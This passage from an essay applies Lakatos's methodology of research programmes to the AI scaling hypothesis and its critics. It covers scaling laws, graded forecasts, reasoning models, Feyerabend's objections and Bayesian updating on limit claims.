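It isn't obvious that a system that predicts text better will do anything else better. The usual reason for expecting this is what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), call the compression hypothesis. The idea is that a network can't have memorised text it has never seen, so to predict that text well it has to learn regularities in the world that produced it. There is some evidence for this. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it, which the network used in choosing its moves.

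Like Marcus's core, this one fits into two sentences:

- General methods of learning and search, given enough computing power, outdo systems into which people have built their own knowledge of the subject.
- Networks that get better at predicting large and varied data gain broader abilities, because they learn how the world behind the data works.

The second sentence contradicts Marcus's claim that networks do not acquire models of the world through scaling alone, so the two programmes are rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still holds a version of the view in that sentence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) describes today's many techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

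The belt includes the type of network, the data, and the share of computing power used for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even the choice of language models is part of the belt. Sutton, quoted in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, does not expect them to represent the leading edge of AI for more than a decade. The positive heuristic is to try a design on small models, estimate how it will perform at larger sizes, train a large model, and then work on whatever limits it.

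### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers call a model's average penalty for poor predictions its *loss*. A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent, as the area of a square relates to the length of its side through the exponent 2. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found roughly

*L* = *a* · *C*^(−0.05)

where *L* is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, *C* is the computing power spent on training, and *a* is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase takes 11 percent off what remains, so a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21 percent in all. Halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. An optimist can point out that the improvement is steady, and a skeptic that it soon becomes ruinously expensive.

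The scaling law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Engineers can therefore train several small models, draw the line, and read off the loss of a larger model they haven't built. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power (the fitted curve also included a constant for the part of text that no model can predict). OpenAI reports that it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and that the final loss was very close to it. Many people thought such a prediction might fail. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeats his 2022 warning that scaling laws are only observations and, like Moore's law about computer chips, might not hold forever.

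The programme's best revision came in 2022. Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This implied that DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was much too large for its training text, and that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, should do better with the same computing power. Hoffmann's team built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

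*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the earlier advice as a plain mistake. It was also the sort of mistake that Lakatos thought healthy programmes make. The new version implied something the old one denied, and a test confirmed it.

### Abilities that nobody names in advance

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of computing power, from a strong one. The weak version would be false if loss stopped falling as developers spent more, which many skeptics have expected. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin put the exponent between −0.1 and −0.35, but Kaplan's −0.05 for language is outside that range, so a fair test has to fix the exponent for each kind of data beforehand. They also find the weak version uninteresting by itself, since few people would care about loss if it had no connection with what models can do.

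The strong version of the scaling hypothesis is that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin adopt a definition from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, on which an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and nobody could easily have predicted when. They conclude that the strong version is not falsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or at what model size. Suppose a larger model learns to interpret figures of speech but still can't plan a train journey. A supporter can count the first as a success and expect the second from a later model, so no result would force the supporter to admit failure.

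Some of the suddenness comes from how testers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. The model's accuracy on each digit has improved steadily, but it seems to have learned arithmetic suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the apparent jumps in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers.

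That finding also suggests a way to defend the scaling hypothesis, since its core doesn't require abilities to be unpredictable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its computing power, and the forecast was roughly accurate. Scott Alexander's bet about image generators specified five pictures and a deadline. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to register more predictions of this kind in advance, and their criticism applies fairly to the many advocates who don't.

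Pachocki, for one, does not predict which capabilities a lower loss will bring. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss of OpenAI's models falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's loss figures, which was that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

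Pachocki's forecast at least concerns the near future. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, which would bring it to 0.7 in two or three months. But without a list of capabilities, almost any impressive new model would count as a success, which makes the forecast as hard to falsify as the skeptics' reply that there are still things AI can't do.

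### Forecasts with dates

Advocates have predicted dates more boldly than the order in which abilities would appear. Taylor has collected and graded many of their forecasts. The 2025 outcomes below follow those grades, and the last two rows concern 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, 2024: a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | Did not happen; OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
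| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025: AI will be writing 90 percent of code | September 2025 | False |
| An X user, 2025: a model will score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | End of 2025 | False; Gemini 3 Pro scored about 37 percent |
| Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, 2025: models will work autonomously for full eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | True on METR's central estimate, at 50 percent reliability |
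| Emad Mostaque, an AI entrepreneur, 2025: AI will probably do any job at a screen better, faster and cheaper than people | 2026 | Almost certainly false |

In 2025 Musk moved the date, saying that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". That is more than he had previously promised for 2025, and less than four weeks of 2026 remain. It is technically a new prediction, but it deserves credit only if it comes true.

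The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. The prediction failed, but he was betting on his own company's work, not on larger language models, so under the register's rules it isn't clearly a failure for scaling.

A more careful forecast, *AI 2027*, did better. The AI Futures Project published this detailed scenario of very rapid progress in early 2025 and later found that, on quantitative measures, progress that year had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario clearly overestimated the pace, but a forecast of hardly any progress would have been much further off.

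Taylor finds that most of the graded forecasts for 2025 expected too much, but warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Other forecasts expected too little. In 2023 Taylor doubted that models would solve certain easy word puzzles by 2025, and concedes having underestimated them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028, but it has been doubling much faster. Superforecasters also underestimated progress, giving AI almost no chance of olympiad gold by 2025.

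A scaling law relates loss to computing power and contains no term for human intelligence, so none of these dates follows from one. The forecaster has to guess how low the loss must go and how soon anyone can pay for the computing power required. When a date passes, advocates can therefore blame the guess and keep the core of their programme, just as Marcus can with his own dates. The failed forecasts still show that belief in scaling has been a poor guide to when general intelligence will arrive.

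### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

From 2024 onward, the biggest gains came from what developers did after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers used this to teach models to write long chains of reasoning, and later to work with tools. OpenAI's published losses, measured on its own unpublished code, show that pretraining contributed little to the first gains. 机器之心 compares these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

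| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40 percent. GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but was less capable than o1 and o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had practically the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning.

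Marcus argued in February 2025 that letting models reason for longer was "probably not enough to rescue the rickety enterprise of generative AI". He said that companies were all showing off mathematics and coding, where they could generate verified training data, and he doubted that the method would work in the open-ended world. He also pointed to hallucinations and high running costs.

The change meets Lakatos's standard because it led to new predictions. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, which implied that more of either would bring further gains. Within a year, models had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad. Epoch AI finds that its capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at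 length. The change also suited the programme's heuristic, since Sutton had named search alongside learning in 2019, and trying many lines of reasoning is a kind of search.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both. That would make the second speed-up a replication of the first. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help to develop AI. If nostalgebraist is right, each company that adopts the method gets a similar speed-up but shouldn't expect a second one from it.

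The change was a setback for one version of the hypothesis. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Progress has since required at least one more idea, which was to reward models for solving problems. The last two years are evidence against the prediction that larger pretraining runs would be enough, even if the new method also improves with computing power.

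Skeptics were too quick to conclude that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then about seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was merely "boring", and the new figures support him. In *gw's Shortform*, the commentator gw (2026) attributes the slow years to OpenAI's failure to scale up its pretraining runs, and the later speedup to two years of research taking effect at once. If so, the slow years did not test the scaling law.

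That explanation is plausible but convenient, and OpenAI's graph can't confirm it because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power, which could refute the law. The measurements also have problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact.

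### Kaplan on algorithmic progress

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Kaplan thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper with Kaplan, announced the same figure and said that outsiders tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's models need.

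This is awkward for the scaling hypothesis, because two of the people who discovered the scaling laws seem to partly agree with its critics. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarise the critics' position as the view that ability depends more on the design of algorithms than on brute-force learning. However, the statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) thinks the largest probably used more. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

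Defenders of scaling can make the stronger reply that many algorithms help only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates that an older type of recurrent network would need about 6 times as much computing power to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the size of the runs for which Google introduced the transformer gives a factor of about 91. A researcher confined to tiny models would have seen much less reason to switch. Some of what Kaplan credits to algorithms may therefore depend on earlier increases in scale, though no one has published the figures needed to say how much.

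Kaplan's statement also doesn't help Marcus much. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the improvements came mostly from better data, better training methods and more efficient networks. These are general methods of the kind Sutton favoured, not the explicit operations over variables that Marcus wanted designers to build in. The statement refutes the idea that progress comes mainly from ever larger training runs, but it is compatible with Sutton's claim that general methods beat built-in knowledge.

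### How the two programmes compare

Judged against Marcus's core claims, the scaling programme has the surprising, confirmed predictions that Lakatos required of a successful rival. The clearest case is a model winning Olympiad gold without symbolic tools, because the scaling hypothesis implied that something like this would happen and Marcus's core claims implied that it wouldn't.

Lakatos also required a programme to explain what its rivals got right, and the scaling programme does less well at this. Chollet was right that larger text predictors would not solve his first puzzles, and Marcus said in advance that reasoning models would improve most where developers could create good synthetic data. Advocates can explain that reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success, which open-ended work rarely provides. This is probably correct, but few of them stressed it beforehand, and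 advocates who accept it must concede that computing power alone doesn't determine which abilities improve.

The meaning of "scaling" has also broadened, much as "hybrid" has for the skeptics who say that tool-using systems prove them right. It once meant larger pretraining runs and now often includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and teams of agents. If any improvement that uses a lot of computing power counts as scaling, the hypothesis makes no risky predictions. Its supporters could make one by predicting, for example, that more reinforcement learning will bring AI-designed tests up to METR's standard by a given date, without experts building in their own rules for what makes a good test.

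| Position | New predictions and their outcomes | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as a power law of computing power | GPT-4's loss forecast from small runs; a smaller model on more text would beat Gopher; both true | Progressive; the recent figures don't test it |
| Larger pretraining runs will be enough for general intelligence | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, if that forecast rested on pretraining; false | Degenerating, and largely abandoned |
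| Unspecified abilities will emerge as loss falls | None specific enough to fail | Degenerating until advocates name the abilities |
| General methods gain broader abilities with more computing power, in pretraining or later | More reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would keep bringing gains; true, most clearly where answers are checkable | Progressive, and ahead of Marcus's core, but with a growing risk that "scaling" covers everything |

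## What a verdict of degeneration can and cannot show

In 1974 the philosopher Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, applied Lakatos's method to an ongoing scientific dispute. Thirteen years later, new data reversed the standing of the two sides. Calling Marcus's core or Bender and Koller's argument degenerating relies on the same method, so it matters how well such verdicts have held up and what they imply when they do.

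### Urbach and the Flynn effect

Urbach compared two explanations of why some groups have higher average IQ scores than others. Environmentalists attributed the differences to living conditions, and hereditarians to inherited differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Urbach concluded that the environmentalist programme was degenerating, at least in comparison with its rival. In Lakatos's terms, this means that environmentalists were explaining results after the event while hereditarians were predicting them. This charge is easy to make because "environment" covers so much. If raising incomes doesn't close a gap, an environmentalist can point to schools, then to diet, then to discrimination, and any of these might be a real cause or just an excuse.

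*IQ, Heritability, and Human Nature* recounts that Fortune and several other magazines had already announced a scientific revolution in which environmentalist theories were in crisis. The magazines reasoned that the social reforms of the 1960s had relied on these theories and had therefore tested them. This assumes that the reforms changed the right conditions by enough. If they didn't, their disappointing results don't count against the theories.

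Lakatos wasn't neutral either. In a 1971 essay, reprinted posthumously in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978), he discussed events that no theory of rationality could explain. These included the disappearance of Mendelian genetics in Stalinist biology and the fall into disrepute of some schools of research on genetic racial differences in English-speaking countries. He seems to have believed, before Urbach's study appeared, that hereditarian research had lost favour for reasons that had little to do with science.

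In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn reported that IQ scores in fourteen countries had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. IQ tests are scaled to a standard deviation of 15 points, so after a 15-point rise the average young person outscores about 84 percent of the previous generation. A population's genes hardly change in that time, so heredity could not explain the rise.

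The Encyclopedia calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method and considers the environmentalists spectacularly vindicated. That fairly describes how the two programmes then stood. Zahar's amendment also lets environmentalists take credit for the rise in IQ scores known as the Flynn effect, whether or not they had predicted it, because nobody had designed their core to explain it. But the Flynn effect shows only that the environment can produce large differences between groups, not what causes any particular gap.

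Critics could have found a weakness in the hereditarian case without waiting for Flynn. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, due to genetic differences. Suppose a gardener plants handfuls of the same seed mix in two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor. Within each plot the soil is uniform, so all the differences in height are genetic and heritability is 100 percent. But the difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the soil. *How heritability misleads about race* makes this objection to *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that argued from the heritability of IQ among white people to a genetic difference between black and white people. Hereditarians could therefore correctly predict how similar relatives will be and still have no evidence about what causes differences between groups. Judging their case requires checking what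 each prediction tests, as well as counting the successful ones.

Hereditarians carried on after 1987, as Lakatos would have allowed. Genetics and Human Agency's *Origin of race differences in intelligence is not a scientific question* describes a long series of exchanges between the psychologist Richard Nisbett and two leading hereditarians, Arthur Jensen and J. Philippe Rushton.

The reversal doesn't strictly refute Lakatos's method, because he always said that a degenerating programme could recover. But if a verdict of degeneration is compatible with anything that happens next, it predicts nothing, which is the fault Lakatos found in bad programmes.

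### Dreyfus on rule-based AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had more success with a verdict on AI itself. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) called rule-based AI "a paradigm case" of a degenerating research programme. In this kind of AI, programmers write facts and rules as symbols, and the computer draws conclusions from them.

Dreyfus credited the concept to Lakatos but defined it differently. On his definition, a degenerating programme starts with impressive results in a narrow area, and researchers then try to extend it. Their techniques keep failing on important phenomena, the work stagnates, and people leave as soon as a progressive alternative appears. The definition doesn't mention novel predictions, which are central to Lakatos's test, and it gives anomalies much more weight than Lakatos did. When Newton published the *Principia*, everyone in the field knew that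 his theory could not properly account for the motion of the moon, and Lakatos thought Newtonians were right to carry on regardless. Dreyfus's definition also includes researchers leaving, whereas Lakatos wanted to judge theories without considering what researchers believe or which programme they choose to work on.

Rule-based AI probably fails Lakatos's test too, because its supporters made bold predictions that turned out false. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In the early 1980s the US Defense Department agreed to fund work on three goals that AI researchers said they could reach in ten years, including a truck that steered itself. Dreyfus reports that after five years and $500 million, none of the goals looked close.

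Dreyfus recognised that researchers might be leaving only because fashions had changed, so he also argued that Cyc, the most ambitious surviving project, would fail. Douglas Lenat's team was writing down millions of everyday facts for Cyc, such as that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus objected that a rule-based program takes longer to find the relevant facts as people add more of them, whereas a person who knows more about a situation finds them more easily. He argued that adding rules about which facts to look up would only give the program more to search through. He expected the dream of building general intelligence this way to be over by the end of the century, and Cyc never produced it.

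Today's hybrid systems complicate this verdict but don't overturn it. The Riemann proof relied on mathlib, which shows that a large store of hand-written symbolic knowledge can be very useful. But the network selected what to use from it, and Dreyfus thought rules could not pick out what is relevant. The core idea of rule-based AI, that intelligence consists in applying rules to facts, has not recovered. The tools that came out of it have, so it would have been a mistake to infer from Dreyfus's verdict that engineers could discard them.

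Dreyfus was much less accurate about neural networks. He welcomed their revival in the 1980s as the end of rule-based AI, but thought they were probably "merely getting [their] deserved chance to fail". He argued that a network would not generalise as people do unless it shared enough of our brain structure, bodies and concerns. In Lenat's example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", Dreyfus thought that working out what "it" refers to depends on imagining how we would feel in Mary's place and on knowing how to get around in the world. Language models, which have no bodies, now routinely interpret sentences like this. Much the same premises had led Dreyfus to a correct prediction about rule-based AI and an incorrect one about neural networks.

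### The neural networks that came back

Neural network research itself once looked finished. Someone who applied Lakatos's test in 1975, during the lean years after Minsky and Papert's theorems, would probably have found few new predictions and no major successes, and called the programme degenerating. In 1986, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work by the leaders of the revival, had 6,000 back orders on the day it went on sale.

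Researchers found better training methods but kept the central idea that a machine could learn abilities nobody knew how to write down as rules. As with Prout's whole-number atomic weights, the problem was in the auxiliary assumptions.

Environmentalism and neural networks recovered and rule-based AI did not, but we can't infer from these three cases that two-thirds of degenerating programmes recover. Philosophers and historians retell them because their outcomes were dramatic, and hardly anyone writes about a programme that degenerated and never recovered. Estimating the recovery rate would require a list of verdicts made before the outcomes were known, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

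### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and a close friend of Lakatos, thought that recoveries like these undermined the whole method. He dedicated his book *Against Method* (1975) to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist". His argument, as the Encyclopedia presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. Some programmes degenerated for a time and then recovered to become excellent science.
2. A rule of method is a bad one if following it would have prevented excellent science.
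3. A verdict of degeneration either implies that people should abandon the programme or has no implications for what they should do.
4. If it implies that they should abandon the programme, following it would have ended the programmes that recovered, so the rule is a bad one.
5. If it has no implications for what they should do, it rules nothing out and is hardly different from "anything goes".
6. So the rule is either harmful or empty.

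Lakatos could hardly reject the second premise, since he had used it against Karl Popper, whose rules would have made scientists give up some of their best theories too early. He answered by distinguishing *appraisal* from *advice*. A philosopher of science can appraise how a programme is doing now, but that does not settle what anyone should do. He thought people could rationally stick with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, provided they didn't deny its poor public record. Lakatos considered it perfectly rational to play a risky game, and wrote that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk."

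Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest them. But Lakatos went beyond appraisal when he wrote, on the same page, that journal editors should generally refuse papers from people working on degenerating programmes, and that research foundations should refuse them money. He added in a footnote that such decisions take common sense and must be open to appeal. Refusing money can easily end a programme. Neural network research survived years of scarce funding partly because it was cheap. A programme that needs a particle accelerator or a billion dollars' worth of computer chips might not survive such a policy, and then nobody would find out whether it could have recovered.

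The fifth step is the weakest. A forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain is useful because people can combine it with what they want, but it doesn't imply that everyone should stay at home. A farmer may be pleased by it, and a couple planning an outdoor wedding may hire a tent. An appraisal can work in the same way. A young researcher can learn from it that a programme is unlikely to succeed, but whether to work on it also depends on what the researcher wants.

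In 1976, Alan Musgrave gave another answer, which was roughly to advise the scientific community instead of individuals. The community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, while any one scientist may reasonably work on a degenerating one. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and its leading programme would advance almost as fast with 95. If the other five have even a modest chance of reviving a neglected programme, the field may well gain by letting them try. This policy would have kept neural networks alive without treating every idea as equally promising. The policy leaves open how many researchers a degenerating programme should get, and for how long, and the Encyclopedia entry, which Musgrave co-wrote, still describes the dilemma as "very much, an open problem". Lakatos's letters to Feyerabend contain no worked-out reply.

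String theory, which tries to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, shows how hard it is to get advice from Lakatos's method. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, conclude that it meets his criterion for a degenerating programme. It had made no new testable predictions, and when physicists failed to derive the known constants of nature from it, some proposed a vast number of universes with different constants. But Johansson and Matsubara don't tell physicists to abandon it, because they see no progressive rival. Later they say that nobody can really call either string theory or its main competitor progressive or degenerating, since neither has had any empirical development. If one paper can reach both conclusions, a verdict on a programme that nobody can test doesn't mean much.

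The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that Lakatos's rule is for historians, who can look back and see which programme was progressing. That avoids Feyerabend's dilemma, but it doesn't help anyone who has to judge a programme while the outcome is still unknown.

### From degeneration to falsehood

Under Lakatos's method, even a correct verdict of degeneration doesn't show that the programme's core is false, and Lakatos knew this. The method sets rules for what he called the game of science, in which a programme succeeds by making novel predictions that come true. The aim of science is truth, so some further principle has to connect success in the game with getting closer to the truth.

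Lakatos made this point against Popper and admitted that it also applied to his own method. Without such a principle, he wrote, "progress" and "degeneration" would be mere honorific titles "awarded in a pure game". He compared confirmed predictions to the birds that Columbus's crew saw above their ship, a sign that land might be near. But Columbus could sail on to check for land, while nobody can compare a theory with the whole truth to see how close it is.

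His solution was to adopt the connecting principle as a conjecture. In one version, the principle is roughly that his method is better suited than any other to approaching the truth in the universe we live in. He conceded that this was "very thin" and even called it ad hoc, since it explained why people play the game of science but did not correct how they play it. He still preferred it to having no principle, because he wanted to be able to say that physics is closer to the truth than astrology.

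It is reasonable to want such a principle, and most people accept something like it without argument. But even if it is true, it shows only that a progressive programme is more likely to be near the truth than a degenerating rival, not that the rival's core is false. A programme with a true core can degenerate because one of its auxiliary assumptions is wrong, because nobody has invented the right technique yet, or because too few people are working on it. Programmes can also flourish with a false core. Newton's made successful predictions for two centuries, and physicists now regard its core as only approximately true. Lakatos thought that, with enough ingenuity and some luck, people could defend any theory progressively for a long time, "even if it is false".

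A poor predictive record is evidence against a programme's core to the extent that the record would be more likely if the core were false than if it were true. The strength of that evidence varies from case to case, and working it out takes a probability calculation. The record is probably weak evidence against Chomsky's universal grammar, because his core is about children and most of the failed predictions were about machines. It should be stronger evidence against Marcus's core, which is directly about machines.

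To judge how far to trust a programme's next prediction, we need only assume that a source that has recently predicted badly on a subject will keep doing so unless something relevant changes. This is a weaker assumption than we need to judge the programme's core. It can be wrong, but unlike Lakatos's principle it can be tested, because anyone with enough dated predictions can check whether past records predicted later ones. It also applies only to subjects on which the source has a record, so Dreyfus's success with rule-based AI would have been a poor reason to trust him about neural networks.

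Urbach's case shows why the two judgments should be kept separate. In 1974 it may have been sensible to distrust environmentalists' forecasts of how much a particular reform would raise test scores, but it was not sensible to conclude that differences between groups were genetic. Similarly, Marcus's core is now a weak reason to expect a network without symbolic tools to fail at some task. Reliable general intelligence might still turn out to need built-in symbolic operations, for example if networks kept making the same kinds of error however engineers trained them, and building in such operations removed those errors.

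## Turning the record into a probability

Bayes's theorem makes it possible to calculate how far a bad record should lower someone's confidence in a programme's core. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1, and evidence *E* changes the odds on a theory like this:

new odds = old odds × P(*E* if the theory is true) / P(*E* if the theory is false)

If *E* was three times as likely with the theory false as with it true, odds of 9 to 1 in the theory's favor become 3 to 1, and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Limit claims are more complicated, because when an AI system passes a test, its success shows that at least one of the core and the test assumption is false, but not which. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes's theorem to work out how much a reasonable person would lower their confidence in each claim in such cases.

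### Newton's moon and Marx's workers

Over the centuries the moon appears to speed up slightly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers took the match as striking evidence for the theory. When John Couch Adams later corrected a mistake in the calculation, the theory no longer matched the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was noticeably changing the speed of the earth's rotation.

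Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, revisits the calculation that persuaded him this wasn't a double standard, though it looks like one. In the calculation, an astronomer starts by giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. Dorling estimated that only about 2 percent of the serious alternatives to Newton's theory, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would have predicted the moon's speeding-up. With these numbers, the mismatch lowers the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.897 and the assumption's from 0.6 to 0.003.

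Newton's theory was safe mainly because its rivals did no better. Dorling found that its starting out more probable than the assumption plays a minor role, though he had thought this mattered a good deal. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption still collapses to 0.07.

Marx's theory had no such protection when workers' living standards rose instead of falling as he had predicted. Rival theories of capitalism made a rise almost certain, so Dorling concludes that the rise was bound to damage Marx's theory severely, whatever auxiliary assumption his followers gave up. Claims about the limits of deep learning resemble Marx's prediction more than Newton's in this respect, because people who accept the scaling hypothesis expect many of the successes that skeptics rule out.

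### One pass

Suppose a skeptic gives the core a probability of 0.9. The skeptic also gives 0.6 to the assumption that no system can pass a certain exam without the ability that networks supposedly lack, and treats the two as independent. If both are true, no network can pass. Suppose a network has a 0.5 chance of passing if only one is true, and 0.8 if neither is. These figures are only for illustration.

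| Core | Test assumption | Probability beforehand | Chance of a pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 |

The products add up to 0.242. If a network passes, the probability of the core is therefore 0.180 / 0.242, or 0.74, and that of the assumption is 0.030 / 0.242, or 0.12, so the skeptic should doubt the assumption about the exam much more than the core.

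Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, stresses that blaming the test for contrary evidence can follow from sound inference and need not be motivated reasoning. It can still lead to a false conclusion. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. He explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, by a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist, though he died convinced that it did.

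The philosopher Michael Strevens refined Dorling's treatment in 2001. He considered evidence that affects the core *only* by showing that the core and the assumption can't both be true. In the table, this amounts to crossing out the first row and rescaling the others, which leaves the core at 0.36 / 0.46, or 0.78. In general, if *h* is the core, *a* the assumption and *d* the evidence,

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a* | *h*)) / (1 − P(*a* | *h*) P(*h*))

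where the bar means "given". The attraction of this formula is that it needs no estimate of how well rival theories predict the evidence, which is usually the most contentious number. But it leaves out some of the case against the skeptic. The core falls to 0.74 in the full calculation, not 0.78, because a pass is likelier when both the core and the assumption are false. Strevens acknowledged that his formula doesn't cover evidence that counts against the core in additional ways. Such evidence is common in disputes about AI, where one side expects the pass.

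The result also depends heavily on the skeptic's confidence in the exam. A critic who was 95 percent sure beforehand that the exam was a fair test can't then attribute a pass mainly to an unfair exam. With the other numbers unchanged, one pass lowers this critic's probability for the core from 0.9 to 0.30, but lowers the probability that the exam is fair only from 0.95 to 0.64.

The core can lose less probability if the skeptic has a specific excuse ready. In the second row of the table, where the core is true and the exam is bad, the network has only an even chance of passing. Suppose the skeptic says the exam is bad because the network has memorised the answers. A pass is then practically certain in that row, so 1 replaces 0.5 and the core ends at 0.85. But this excuse also implies that the network will fail on fresh questions, so a pass on those would count against the core.

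### Three passes

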